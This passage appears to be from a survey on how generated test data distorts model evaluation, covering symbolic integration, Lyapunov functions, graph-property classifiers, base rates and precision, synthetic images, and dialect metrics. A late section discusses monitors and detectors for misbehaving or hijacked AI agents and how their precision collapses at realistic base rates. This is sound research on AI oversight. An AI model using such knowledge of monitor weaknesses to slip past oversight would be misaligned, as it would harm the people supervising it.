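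Lample and Charton think the low scores are caused by length. A model trained on backward data learns that integrating makes an expression shorter, which is usually false for forward problems. The forward-trained model's 88.9% on by-parts problems fits this explanation, because those problems are about as short as forward ones. But the generators also differ in which functions they tend to produce, and the study doesn't separate that from length. The researchers describe the low scores as a consequence of data generation rather than a failure to generalise. The scores seem to reflect both, since a correct method for integrating would work even when the answer was longer than the problem.

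Adding by-parts data to the backward data raised accuracy on forward problems from 27.5% to 56.1%, even though the model hadn't trained on the forward generator. But an evaluator who tested only on problems from the two training generators would have seen scores of 99.7% and 99.5%, and no sign that the model failed on 44% of forward problems.

Adding forward data to the training set then raised the forward score to 94.3%, but this is an in-distribution accuracy, because the test's generator also produced some of the training data. It shows that the network can learn forward problems as well as the other two kinds, but not how it would do on problems from a fourth source.

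### Davis's objections to the test set

Lample and Charton also compared their model with commercial algebra programs. On 500 backward problems, the model's first answer was right 98.4% of the time, while Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. They left out forward problems because an algebra program had already solved all of them. This was reasonable, but it meant that every problem in the comparison came from a generator used to train the model.

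In *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, Davis (2019) called the model an impressive accomplishment but objected to the claim that it outperformed Mathematica. The backward test consists largely of very long functions that have much shorter integrals. Davis considered this a niche that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prioritise.

The review also lists kinds of problem that the test set misses:

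- **Disguised simple functions.** The function sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)) always equals 1, so its integral is x. Backward generation can't produce it, because the derivative of x is just 1. Forward generation is extremely unlikely to, and Lample and Charton's data cleaning rewrites sin²(x) + cos²(x) as 1 anyway.
- **Reordered factors.** The derivative of f(g(h(x))) is a product of three factors. A given program probably always writes them in the same order, so a model could come to depend on that order without the test revealing it.
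- **Mixtures.** The generators are unlikely to produce the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward one.
- **Functions with no elementary integral.** Most complicated functions have none, but every problem in the data has one. The model always writes an answer, so on these functions it would always be wrong, whereas Mathematica would normally give up.

Davis acknowledges that some of these gaps are easy to fix. Running a good simplifier first would handle the disguised functions. A program can also reject wrong answers by differentiating them, although checking long expressions this way also requires a powerful simplifier. Davis ran no experiments, so the review shows that the test set couldn't detect these failures but doesn't show how often the model would have failed.

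### Problems that differ only in their constants

A generator can also produce test problems that are nearly the same as training problems. Piotrowski, Urban and colleagues (2019), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?*, checked Lample and Charton's data for this. They replaced every number with the same placeholder and every minus sign with a plus, so that 3·cos(2x) and −5·cos(4x) would count as a match. Then they looked for each test problem in the training data:

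| Generator | Test examples | No match when ignoring constants | No match when ignoring constants and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 9,319 | 80% | 75% |
| Forward | 9,986 | 44% | 35% |
| By parts | 7,777 | 30% | 24% |

About three quarters of the by-parts test examples therefore had a near-copy in training. Removing exact duplicates, the usual protection against leakage, would not have removed these near-copies.

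The near-copies probably did little to raise the accuracies, though. Suppose the same percentages hold for the problems that Lample and Charton scored, and that each model made all its mistakes on problems without a match. The backward-trained model would still have solved 99.6% of the unmatched backward problems, and the forward-trained model at least 89% of the unmatched forward problems. Piotrowski and colleagues found something similar in their data on rewriting polynomials. There, 5–15% of the test examples matched training examples except for variable names, and removing them lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

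Even so, a model can solve a problem but fail when its constants change. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the published model that Lample and Charton had trained on data from all three generators. The model correctly integrated 30·cos(39x) but not 17·cos(83x). The generators start with whole numbers from −5 to 5 and produce larger ones only through steps such as differentiating and simplifying, so a coefficient like 83 is probably rare in the training data.

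Welleck and colleagues also changed or combined problems that the model had already solved:

| Test | First answer wrong | All 50 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| k·cos(mx), with k and m up to 100 | 28.2% | 10.6% |
| A solved problem multiplied by a number up to 100 | 16.3% | 5.4% |
| The sum of two solved problems | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| The sum of four solved problems | 79.2% | 52.5% |
| The sum of two solved powers of x | 84.9% | 70.8% |

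The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a model that applied this rule would have solved every sum in the table. The researchers built the sums of two and four problems using only short, solved problems from the validation data to keep the totals within the lengths seen in training, so excessive length doesn't explain those failures. These sums are also the closest thing to a test of Davis's point about mixtures, although the researchers didn't deliberately pair forward problems with backward ones.

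The model also failed on some problems that are much easier than anything in the table. The integral of the constant −136 is −136x, but the model's answer simplified to −128x. Welleck and colleagues found this failure with a search program that repeatedly alters problems and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. Because the search selects for failures, it can't estimate how common they are.

The model's scores also fell when the researchers kept the original generator and changed only the number of operations in each problem. The model's first answer was wrong 1.6% of the time on problems with up to 15 operations, as in training, and 59.2% of the time on problems with 35.

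### Generators based on Liouville's theorem

Later generators use what mathematicians know about the form of an integral. Liouville's theorem states that if f has an elementary integral, the integral can be written as

v₀ + c₁·log(v₁) + … + cₘ·log(vₘ),

where the c's are constants and the v's are built from the same functions as f. So the only new functions an integral can introduce are logarithms.

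*Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2023) describes a generator based on the Risch algorithm, an integration method that relies on this theorem. The generator leaves parts of a problem blank, works out the conditions under which the algorithm would find an integral, and fills in the blanks to meet those conditions. Some of the blanks can hold whole functions, which lets the generator vary the length of a problem and avoid near-copies. But this version handles only logarithms and exponentials that aren't nested, and it can't handle complicated denominators.

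The same three researchers removed most of these restrictions a year later. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024), in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, go back to choosing an answer and differentiating it, but they give the answer the form in Liouville's theorem. Their example shows why this helps. An ordinary backward generator might draw the answer

1/log(x) + 1/log²(x),

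whose derivative is

−1/(x·log²(x)) − 2/(x·log³(x)).

Every denominator contains log(x) to at least the second power. A term like 1/(x·log(x)) appears only if the answer also includes log(log(x)), which a random draw is unlikely to add. The Liouville generator is designed to take the factors of the answer's denominator, here log(x), and add their logarithms.

Barket and colleagues found no two matching problems in a sample of 100,000 from this generator, even when they ignored the coefficients. Problems and answers were also closer in length than in backward data, although the problems were still longer than their answers on average. The generator can nest functions and include non-elementary special functions. For elementary functions, though, it mainly changes how often each kind of problem appears, because an ordinary backward generator could in principle draw the same answers.

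The generators are still very unlikely to produce disguised simple functions like Davis's example, and none covers the range of lengths between the forward data and the Liouville data.

Researchers can also combine data from several generators. In *Transformers to Predict the Applicability of Symbolic Integration Routines*, Barket, England and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict which of Maple's integration methods would work on a given function. Maple is a commercial algebra program. They used equal amounts of data from six generators: Lample and Charton's three, the Risch and Liouville generators, and one based on substitution. Accuracy was between 93% and 99% for each method, but the 60,000 test functions came from the same six generators.

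In their 2023 paper, Barket and colleagues suggested using Maple's own test suite as an independent test. It contains 8,174 elementary functions with elementary integrals, and it grew partly out of users' requests and bug reports. The problems average 2.6 operands and the answers 6.5, so by this rough measure answers tend to be longer than problems. The same is true of forward data, but not of the backward data on which the 2019 model beat Mathematica. The suite is too small to train a large network but big enough to test one. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) lists the lack of benchmark datasets as an obstacle to comparing methods in this field.

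### Finding Lyapunov functions

Backward generation is especially useful for problems that nobody has a general method for solving, because forward generation is then limited to the cases that existing solvers can handle. One such problem is finding a *Lyapunov function*, which proves that a system of changing quantities is stable. The function V must be zero at the system's resting point and positive everywhere else, grow without limit far from that point, and never increase as the system changes.

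Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, generated stable systems by choosing V first. The simplest way to do this is to make the system always move in the direction in which V falls fastest. For V = x² + y², that gives

x′ = −2x, y′ = −2y,

where x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y change. But then a model could recover V just by integrating the two equations and reversing the sign, which is a much easier problem than finding Lyapunov functions in general.

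To prevent this, the researchers multiply the downhill motion by random functions that are never negative and add random motion along which V stays constant. In the example, adding three times (−y, x) gives

x′ = −2x − 3y, y′ = 3x − 2y.

V still falls along every path, but it is now harder to work out from the equations. The researchers also avoid a standard way of constructing the added motion, because it would leave a recognisable factor in the equations that a model could use to work out V.

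The main model solved 100% of new problems from its own generator, with 50 guesses at each. It solved 73% of systems made forwards, by drawing random equations and running a solver that works on small cases. Alfarano and colleagues reason that a model that had only learned to reverse the generator would have scored close to zero on these systems. The result is good evidence that the model had learned more than that, but the score on its own test set overstated its accuracy on the forward-made systems by 27 points.

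The model solved only 35% of a second forward set, partly because the task was different. The answers in that set are *barrier functions*, which can be zero away from the resting point, and many of them aren't Lyapunov functions. Adding 300 such examples to a million backward ones raised the score to 89%. As with the integration models, the training data now included examples from the test's generator. But the score on the first forward set also rose, from 73% to 83%, without any examples from that set. Three hundred examples can't cover many new systems, so they probably taught the model more about what the solver's answers look like than about how to find them.

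Alfarano and colleagues then drew random systems without checking whether they were stable. They removed the ones that were easy to recognise as unstable, which left 65,215 small polynomial systems. The model trained with the 300 extra examples found a valid Lyapunov function for 11.8% of them, and the best existing method they tried found one for 4.3%. Nobody knows how many of the other systems are stable, so the model's accuracy on the stable ones could be anywhere from 11.8% to 100%.

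## Balanced and unbalanced test sets

A generator that makes positive and negative instances separately also fixes the number of each. Researchers often choose equal numbers, because a model learns little about a label that is rare in its training data. Over the whole problem space, one label can be hundreds or millions of times more common than the other. A model with the same error rates on a balanced test set and on the whole space can therefore have very different precision on the two.

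### Precision at different base rates

Take N instances with a base rate of b, and a model with recall r and false-positive rate f. The model labels N·b·r of the positive instances correctly. It also labels N·(1 − b)·f of the negative ones as positive. Dividing the correct positive answers by all the positive answers gives

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

On a balanced set, b is ½ and the formula shrinks to r/(r + f).

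The crude connectivity rule that counts the lines at A and B has a recall of 92.9% and a false-positive rate of 18.7% on the exhaustive set for five points. If those two rates stay the same while the base rate changes, the other measures come out like this:

| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of the best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.4% (exhaustive set) | 96.7% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
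| 50% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 35.6% | 82.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 4.8% | 81.4% | 99% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy falls by less than ten points, while precision falls nearly to zero. When positives are rare, accuracy is almost equal to the share of negatives that the model classifies correctly.

The formula assumes that the two rates are the same in both sets. That is reasonable if both sets draw their positives the same way and their negatives the same way, and differ only in how many of each they include.

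Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the formula on real data. Their detector flagged sudden jumps in US stock futures prices to identify the dates of economic announcements, and they checked the flags against official calendars. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates. On the US central bank's own meeting dates, every candidate was a real announcement, so precision had to be 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of the candidates were real and precision was 91%. On a wider range of business days, only 10.5% were real and precision fell to 18.3%.

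The formula predicted a precision of 17.7% for the last set, whereas averaging the precisions from the first two sets would have given 95.5%. This is a good result for the formula but not a pure test of it, because Huang and colleagues used each set's own recall in the calculation. The detector's recall was about 90% on the first set and 66% on the last.

### Counting a decision tree's errors over every graph

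An evaluator needs to know the model's errors over the whole problem space to measure how much a balanced test set distorts precision. In 2020, Usman and colleagues found a way to count these errors without listing every case. They trained decision trees to recognise properties of small directed graphs, in which each line has a direction and can connect a point to itself. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, which here check whether particular lines are present.

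One of the properties was being a partial order. In a graph with this property, no two points have lines in both directions between them, and if lines run from x to y and from y to z, another runs from x to z. For example, "must be finished before" gives a partial order on a list of tasks. A graph of five points has 25 possible lines, counting those from a point to itself. Each line is either present or absent, so it takes 25 bits to describe the graph, and there are 2^25 (about 33.6 million) possible five-point graphs.

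The method, MCML ("Model Counting meets Machine Learning"), turns both the tree and the property into logical formulas. Each path through the tree that ends in "yes" is a list of conditions on the bits, so all the "yes" paths together make one formula. Combining that formula with the property's formula gives the true positives, and combining it with the property's negation gives the false positives. A program called a model counter then counts the inputs that satisfy each combination.

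For example, suppose an input has two bits, a and b, and is positive only if both are 0. A small tree checks only a and answers "yes" if it is 0 and "no" if it is 1.

| | Condition | Inputs (a, b) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | a is 0, and both bits are 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| False positives | a is 0, but not both bits are 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| False negatives | a is 1, but both bits are 0 | None | 0 |
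| True negatives | a is 1, and not both bits are 0 | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2 |

The tree's accuracy is 75% and its precision is 50%. On a balanced set, its precision would be 75%, because it misclassifies only one of the three negative inputs.

If the input had 23 more bits that affected neither the tree nor the property, every count would be 2^23 times larger. A model counter can multiply by 2^23 without going through the extra inputs, and shortcuts like this make the method practical. The method gives the same information as an exhaustive test set, for spaces that may be too large to list.

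### Partial orders

The most striking result came from a tree for partial orders. The researchers had removed symmetric copies, which are graphs that differ only in how their points are named, from its training and test data. The tree's precision was 0.9936 on the balanced test set but 0.0059 over the whole space, where only about one "yes" in 170 was correct. Its accuracy over the whole space was still 0.9675.

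Precision can fall because the base rate is lower or because the false-positive rate is higher. Only a higher false-positive rate means that the tree is doing worse on the instances themselves, so falls like this do not necessarily show that the trees generalise poorly, although the study interprets them that way.

With the symmetric copies kept, the base rate explains nearly all of the fall in precision. On balanced data, the tree had an accuracy of 0.9934 and a recall of 0.9991. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of recall and the share of negatives labelled correctly, so the tree labelled 98.77% of negatives correctly and had a false-positive rate of 1.23%. Its precision on the balanced test set was therefore 98.8%.

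The study's rule for choosing graph sizes implies graphs with five points. Of the 2^25 such graphs, 135,392 (0.4%) are partial orders. If the tree's two rates were the same over the whole space as on the test set, it would correctly label about 135,300 graphs as partial orders and wrongly give that label to about 411,000 others. That would give a precision of 24.8%, and the model counter computed 24.1%. The tree therefore performed almost as well on the whole space as its test-set rates predicted. It still produced about three false positives for every true positive, because there are 247 negatives for every positive.

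### When the false-positive rate changes too

With the symmetric copies removed, the trees did get worse. For antisymmetry, the property that no two points have lines in both directions, the study's figures imply that the tree's false-positive rate was about 1.3% on the test set and 3.2% over the full space, an increase that a change in the base rate cannot explain. Antisymmetry is also much more common than being a partial order, and holds for 5.6% of all graphs with five points. At that base rate, with recall near 100%, the higher false-positive rate would cut precision from about 82% to 65%.

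Both the rarity of positives and a higher false-positive rate seem to have reduced the partial-order tree's precision, from 0.9936 on its balanced test set to 0.0059 over the whole space. The test-set precision means that the false-positive rate there was at most 0.64%. Over the whole space, 3.25% of the tree's answers were wrong, and nearly all of those must have been false positives because there are so few positives to miss. If the false-positive rate had stayed at 0.64%, precision would have been about 3%. The low base rate therefore accounts for most of the fall, and the extra false positives account for the rest, from about 3% to 0.6%.

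A likely reason for the extra errors is that removing symmetric copies leaves only some of the possible labelings of each graph. A decision tree tests particular positions, such as the line from point 1 to point 3. Some positions may predict the property better in the remaining labelings than across all labelings, and a tree that relied on them would make more mistakes on the labelings missing from its training data. The study's conclusion about poor generalisation fits these trees much better than the ones trained with the copies.

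### Neural networks and smaller graphs

*QuantifyML* (Usman, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2021) extended the counting method to neural networks by translating each trained network into a C program and then into a formula. The model counters couldn't handle networks with more than 16 inputs, so the graphs had only four points. There are 65,536 such graphs, few enough to list.

Their network for partial orders had better accuracy over the space than on its test set, and far worse precision:

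| | Test set | All 65,536 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Precision | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| Recall | 70.5% | 72.6% |

The network's accuracy rose because it was better at recognising negatives than positives, and negatives make up 94.7% of the space. Its false-positive rate rose only slightly, from about 14% to 16%. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would think the test set had been too hard, even though a program that always answered "no" would be right on 94.7% of the graphs, far more than the network.

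Some of the other differences in *QuantifyML* are unrelated to the base rate or how the model generalises. A decision tree for non-strict orders, which are partial orders where every point has a line to itself, scored 100% on every measure on its test set. Over the full space, its precision was 10.7% and its false-positive rate was 2.8%. The test scores are consistent with a test set of 44 graphs, of which 21 were negative. A model that mislabels 2.8% of negatives has a 55% chance of labelling all 21 correctly, so chance could explain the perfect score.

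The oddest result is for the connex property, which requires a line in at least one direction between any two points. The tree's recall fell from 100% on the test set to 6.25%. A change in base rate doesn't affect recall, so the drop must have another cause. The training data probably used a stricter definition than the model counter, one that also requires a line from every point to itself. With four points, 729 graphs meet the stricter definition and 11,664 meet the looser one. That is 16 times as many, and 6.25% is one sixteenth. If the definitions did differ, the tree correctly learned the one in its training data, and the fall in recall measures a disagreement about labels.

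### Which negatives the test set contains

Two balanced test sets with the same positives can give very different scores, because there are many ways to choose the negatives. Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two of these ways in *Property-Driven Evaluation of GNN Expressiveness at Scale*. They trained graph neural networks, which take graphs as input, on 16 properties. In one family of datasets, the negatives were random graphs without the property. In the other, each negative was a positive graph with one or two lines added or removed.

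Several of the properties concern functions, which are graphs where every point has exactly one outgoing line. Networks trained with random negatives had near-perfect scores on these properties when the test negatives were also random, even though the test graphs were larger than the training graphs. When the test negatives were near-misses, the scores dropped to around 0.5, about what guessing would achieve.

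Counting lines could produce this pattern. A function on ten points has exactly ten lines, while a random graph on ten points has about 50 of a possible 100. A rule that classifies any graph with fewer than 30 lines as a function would be right on every function and wrong on about one random graph in 60,000. On a balanced set of functions and near-misses, it would classify every graph as a function and score 50%. Che and colleagues don't show that their networks counted lines, but networks trained on near-misses did much better at telling functions from near-misses. For one function-related property, nearly all of those networks scored close to perfect.

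Random negatives are risky even for an evaluator who wants to weight every graph equally. The line-counting rule has a false-positive rate below 0.002% under that weighting, but only about one in 10^20 graphs with ten points is a function, so practically all of the rule's positive classifications would be wrong.

### When always giving the same answer scores well

Test sets that keep the natural balance of the problem space have the opposite problem. A constant guess of the most common answer can score well on them, as it did on the exhaustive set of query pairs. The accuracy of that guess is called the *majority-class baseline*. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that, for a rare event, such a guess can reach 99% accuracy without detecting a single case.

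The baseline also matters for questions with more than two answers. In Charton's experiments on the greatest common divisor, the answer is 1 for about 61% of uniformly drawn pairs. Two of the models, which wrote numbers in base 211 and base 997, scored 61.3%. Of the answers from 1 to 100, they got only 1 right, so a program that always printed "1" would have done as well.

A model working in base 2 scored 81.6% but got only seven greatest common divisors right, the powers of two from 1 to 64. In base 2, the number of zeros at the end of a number shows which powers of two divide it, so the model could find these divisors by comparing the two inputs' trailing zeros. The chance that two random whole numbers have k as their greatest common divisor is close to 6/(π²k²). Adding this up for the seven divisors gives 81%, so the accuracy reflects little more than which few divisors the model gets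 right.

Charton's stratified test set, with its evenly spread answers, exposes such models. It had 100,000 pairs, as did the natural set of uniformly drawn pairs, and the program built it backwards:

1. Pick the answer k, with every whole number from 1 to 100 equally likely.
2. Draw two numbers up to a million divided by k, and redraw them until they have no common factor.
3. Multiply both by k.

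The stratified set has about 1,000 pairs for each answer, while in the natural set the answer 97 would come up about six times. Always answering "1" does very well on the natural set but scores 1% on the stratified one.

A model's accuracy on the natural set can change sharply while its score on the balanced set stays the same. One model, trained on data with evenly spread answers, fell from 81% accuracy on the natural set at one checkpoint to 6% at the next, but got 14 of the 100 answers right both times. The model sorted pairs into groups and gave every pair in a group the same answer. The largest group held all the pairs with no common factor of 2 or 5, so their correct answers included 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the first checkpoint, the model's answer for this group was 1, which is right for most pairs in the natural set. By the next checkpoint, it had switched to 11 and 19. The model could tell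 the groups apart equally well at both checkpoints, but it never had a good way to choose among the answers within a group.

### Changing the balance of the training data

Balanced training data lead to many false positives. Training on the natural balance improves precision, but it has a drawback.

Suppose one branch of a decision tree receives 20% of all partial orders and 1% of all other graphs. In balanced training data, positives on that branch outnumber negatives by 20 to 1, so the tree labels it "yes". Over the whole space of five-point graphs, where there are 247 negatives for every positive, negatives on the branch outnumber positives by about 12 to 1. A tree trained on the natural balance would label it "no", which would avoid many false positives but miss a fifth of the partial orders. Only the cut-off for a "yes" label would differ, since the tree would have no new information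 about the graphs on that branch.

A training set with the natural balance also contains very few positives. A sample of 10,000 five-point graphs would contain about 40 partial orders. Total orders, in which every pair of points is also in a definite order, are so rare that a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none for larger graphs. On 13 points, fewer than one graph in 10^41 is a total order.

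Charton's experiments show that changing the balance of the training data can improve one measure of performance while worsening another. A base-10 model trained on many small numbers as well as large ones was 97.6% accurate on natural pairs and got 48 of the 100 answers right. Making large answers more common in training, so that the answer k appeared in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/k², lowered its accuracy to 94.3% but raised the number of right answers to 65. Whether that is an improvement depends on the target distribution.

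The same change cut the base-2 model's accuracy from 94.4% to 16.5%, and the number of distinct answers it got right from 25 to 17. The model failed to learn the answer 1, which Charton attributes to a lack of examples. Giving rare answers a larger share of the training data necessarily leaves a smaller share for common ones such as 1.

### Measures to report

Evaluators should report recall and the false-positive rate first, each with the number of instances used to calculate it. Neither depends on how many positives and negatives the evaluator chose to include, and together they let a reader work out precision for any base rate. If there are several kinds of negative, such as random graphs and near-misses, evaluators should report a separate false-positive rate for each.

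Precision is useful only when reported with a base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, reports precision at a stated base rate, calculated with the formula above instead of from the mix in the test set. Since evaluators rarely know the true base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving precision over a plausible range. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless calls has a precision of 47.6% if one call in 100 is an attack. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, precision is 8.3%, and raising it to 47.4% would require cutting false alarms tenfold.

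A different base rate can change which of two models looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares a single detector of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several. When 1% of images are AI-generated, the single detector has a precision of 57% and the ensemble 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The paper's main results suggest the opposite order.

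The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall into one number, has the same problem. In *QuantifyML*, a tree for strict orders (partial orders where no point has a line to itself) had an F1 score of 0.96 on its balanced test set and 0.19 over all four-point graphs. Its recall was 100% on both, and its accuracy rose from 95.5% on the test set to 97.2% over all the graphs.

The majority-class baseline should be reported alongside the two error rates, not instead of them. For strict orders on four points, always answering "no" is 99.7% accurate, compared with 97.2% for the tree, but it misses every strict order, while the tree finds them all.

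### Detecting rare misbehaviour by AI agents

Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in one of every 10,000 sessions. A monitor catches 99% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless sessions. On a balanced test set, its accuracy and precision would both be 99%.

A million real sessions would include 100 cases of misbehaviour, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms would be correct, a precision of about 1%. The monitor could still be useful, since reviewers could find nearly all the misbehaviour by checking about 10,000 sessions instead of a million, but shutting down an agent at every alarm would be a mistake about 99% of the time.

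Published tests of such monitors differ greatly from these conditions. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that benchmarks set the share of misuse "far above any deployment base rate". *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) examines 11 evaluations of systems that look for hijacked or otherwise abnormal agents in records of the agents' actions. In the test sets that included both normal and abnormal samples, 16% to 86% of samples were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

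They also trained their own detectors. One of them scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 88% of the time. With a threshold set on the training data, it caught 77% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, and at 0.1% it would be 0.4%.

The kind of harmless session affected precision about as much as the base rate did. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", the benchmark's more difficult harmless sessions. With 2% of sessions hijacked, precision would be 11.7% if all the rest were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. An evaluator who knew the base rate could therefore still be wrong about precision by a factor of three if they assumed the wrong mix of harmless sessions.

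If one session in 10,000 involves misbehaviour, a monitor needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01% or lower for half of its alarms to be right. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues had 825 negative sessions in their main test. One of their detectors flagged none of them and caught 76% of the attacks, but its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.4%. At one attack per 10,000 sessions, a detector with that rate would have a precision of about 2%.

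## Test data written by generative models or by shared rules

When a generator is a program with written rules, a reader can work out from those rules which instances it leaves out. A generative model, such as one that makes pictures from text, has no written rules, so the only way to find out what it leaves out is to compare its output with real data.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, did this for 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They picked 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, including goldfish, teapots and school buses. Given only the name of a class, each generator made 500 pictures of it, or 100,000 pictures in all. The researchers trained a separate copy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on each generator's pictures. They then tested it on new pictures from the same generator and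 on real photographs. These are the results for seven of the generators:

| Generator | Accuracy on its own new pictures | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2023) | 51.6% | 30.5% |
| SDXL Turbo (2023) | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 93.3% | 24.7% |
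| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The same network scored 73.0% on the real photographs when it trained on 100,000 real ones, so the task was not beyond it.

Across all 13 generators, classifiers with higher accuracy on their own generator's pictures tended to have lower accuracy on real photographs, with a rank correlation of about −0.77. The three classifiers with the highest same-generator accuracy had the three lowest accuracies on real photographs. Someone who used same-generator accuracy to choose a source of training data would have picked SDXL Turbo, which had the second-lowest accuracy on real photographs.

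A likely reason is that classification is easier when all the pictures of a class look alike. If every school bus is yellow, spotless and seen from the front left, a network can learn very little and still recognise the next one, but what it has learned won't help it recognise a muddy bus seen from behind.

Wrong labels could also contribute to the gap, but they probably explain only a small part of it. Given only the word "drumstick", a generator might make a picture of a chicken leg, although the ImageNet class is for the sticks used to play drums. But a classifier that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on real photographs did comparatively well on the generated pictures, so most of the pictures must match their labels.

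### Density and coverage

The researchers measured how narrow each generator's output was using two quantities from a 2020 paper by Naeem and colleagues. Computing either one starts with turning every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images are close together. Each real image then gets a neighbourhood that extends to its k-th nearest real image, for some small k.

- *Density* is the average number of real images' neighbourhoods that a generated image falls into, divided by k.
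- *Coverage* is the share of real images that have at least one generated image in their neighbourhood.

Suppose real photographs of golden retrievers form ten equal, well-separated clusters, such as dogs in snow, dogs on sofas and close-up portraits. A generator that makes only typical portraits would have high density, because each of its pictures falls into many neighbourhoods. Its coverage would be at most 10%, because none of its pictures are near the other nine clusters.

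Many of the generators that produced poor training data showed this pattern of high density and low coverage. Adamkiewicz and colleagues conclude that newer generators have come to produce only a small range of attractive pictures, often with the main object sharp and centred against a plain or blurred background. The generators that follow instructions most closely tended to produce the worst training data when the instruction was only a class name.

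The best evidence for this account comes from changing the prompts. The researchers had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then added these descriptions to the class names in the generators' prompts. Coverage rose, density fell and accuracy on real photographs improved, especially for the generators that had done badly with class names alone. This makes narrow output a likely cause of the gap, but describing real photographs isn't much of a remedy, since anyone who has them could train on them directly.

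The generated pictures also differed from real photographs in ways that narrowing can't explain. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had low density as well as low coverage, so many of their pictures were unlike any real photograph. Fine texture was also a problem, since classifiers that saw only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so had to rely on texture, lost more accuracy relative to real data than classifiers that saw only the shapes in a scene. Detailed descriptions hardly helped with texture.

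Bad texture may come from the step in which these generators compress and decompress images. To test this, the researchers put real photographs through Flux's compression and trained a classifier on the results. It still scored 70.6%, so compression accounts for only about 2 points of the 54-percentage-point gap between Flux-dev and real photographs.

The study covers only openly available generators and 200 classes, but it found the gap in locating objects as well as in naming them. A network trained on Qwen-Image pictures located objects with an average precision of 69.5 on that generator's pictures and 3.1 on real ones.

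### A scoring list shared with the training data

The image classifiers' answers were marked correctly, but marks can be misleading when the scoring rules come from the same source as the training data.

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, found this in work on Korean regional dialects. Recordings of real speech exist, but their licence forbids sharing them. Han wanted to know how much of the benefit of training on these recordings a model could get from synthetic examples. Rules generated the synthetic examples from standard Korean by swapping in regional word forms and endings, called markers. Han had extracted these markers from the real data.

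Han's *recovery rate* compares three versions of one language model: the base model without dialect training, a version trained on synthetic examples and a version trained on real ones.

recovery = (synthetic − base) / (real − base)

Recovery is 0% if synthetic training doesn't help and 100% if it helps as much as real training. For example, one way to score a model's dialect writing is to measure how many short character sequences it shares with a human speaker's sentence. On this measure, the base model scored 45.19, the version trained on real data scored 64.21, and one trained on 26,600 synthetic examples scored 58.97. Recovery was therefore 13.78 / 19.02, or 72.4%.

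Two other measures, which counted the markers in what the model wrote, made the synthetic data look much better. Recovery was 92.3% for "dialectness", the overall use of markers, and 119.3% for how well the markers matched the requested region. By the second measure, synthetic data seemed to work better than the real speech it imitated.

Han then compared the markers used for scoring with the forms that the rules could produce. In all five regions, the rules could produce every scoring marker. For the island of Jeju, for example, they could produce 13,913 forms, including all 12,790 that earned points. No test sentence had leaked into training, but the synthetic data had taught the model the words that the scorer counted.

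To measure the effect, Han split the markers before making new training data. The rules could use 80% of them, and the other 20% were only for scoring. Two versions of the model, each trained on 8,600 synthetic examples, had these recovery rates:

| Measure | Rules could use every marker | Rules lacked the withheld 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, counting only withheld markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
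| Region match, counting only withheld markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Translating dialect into standard Korean | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region of a sentence | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to human dialect writing | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The last three measures, which don't use the marker list, rose by 2 to 3 points. That is no more than the difference Han saw between two training runs with different random seeds.

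The 8.1% does show a weakness, since the model hardly ever used dialect words that its rules had not supplied. But the 91.8% mostly reflected whether the rules had supplied the words on the scoring list, so it was not evidence that the model had a broader command of the dialect.

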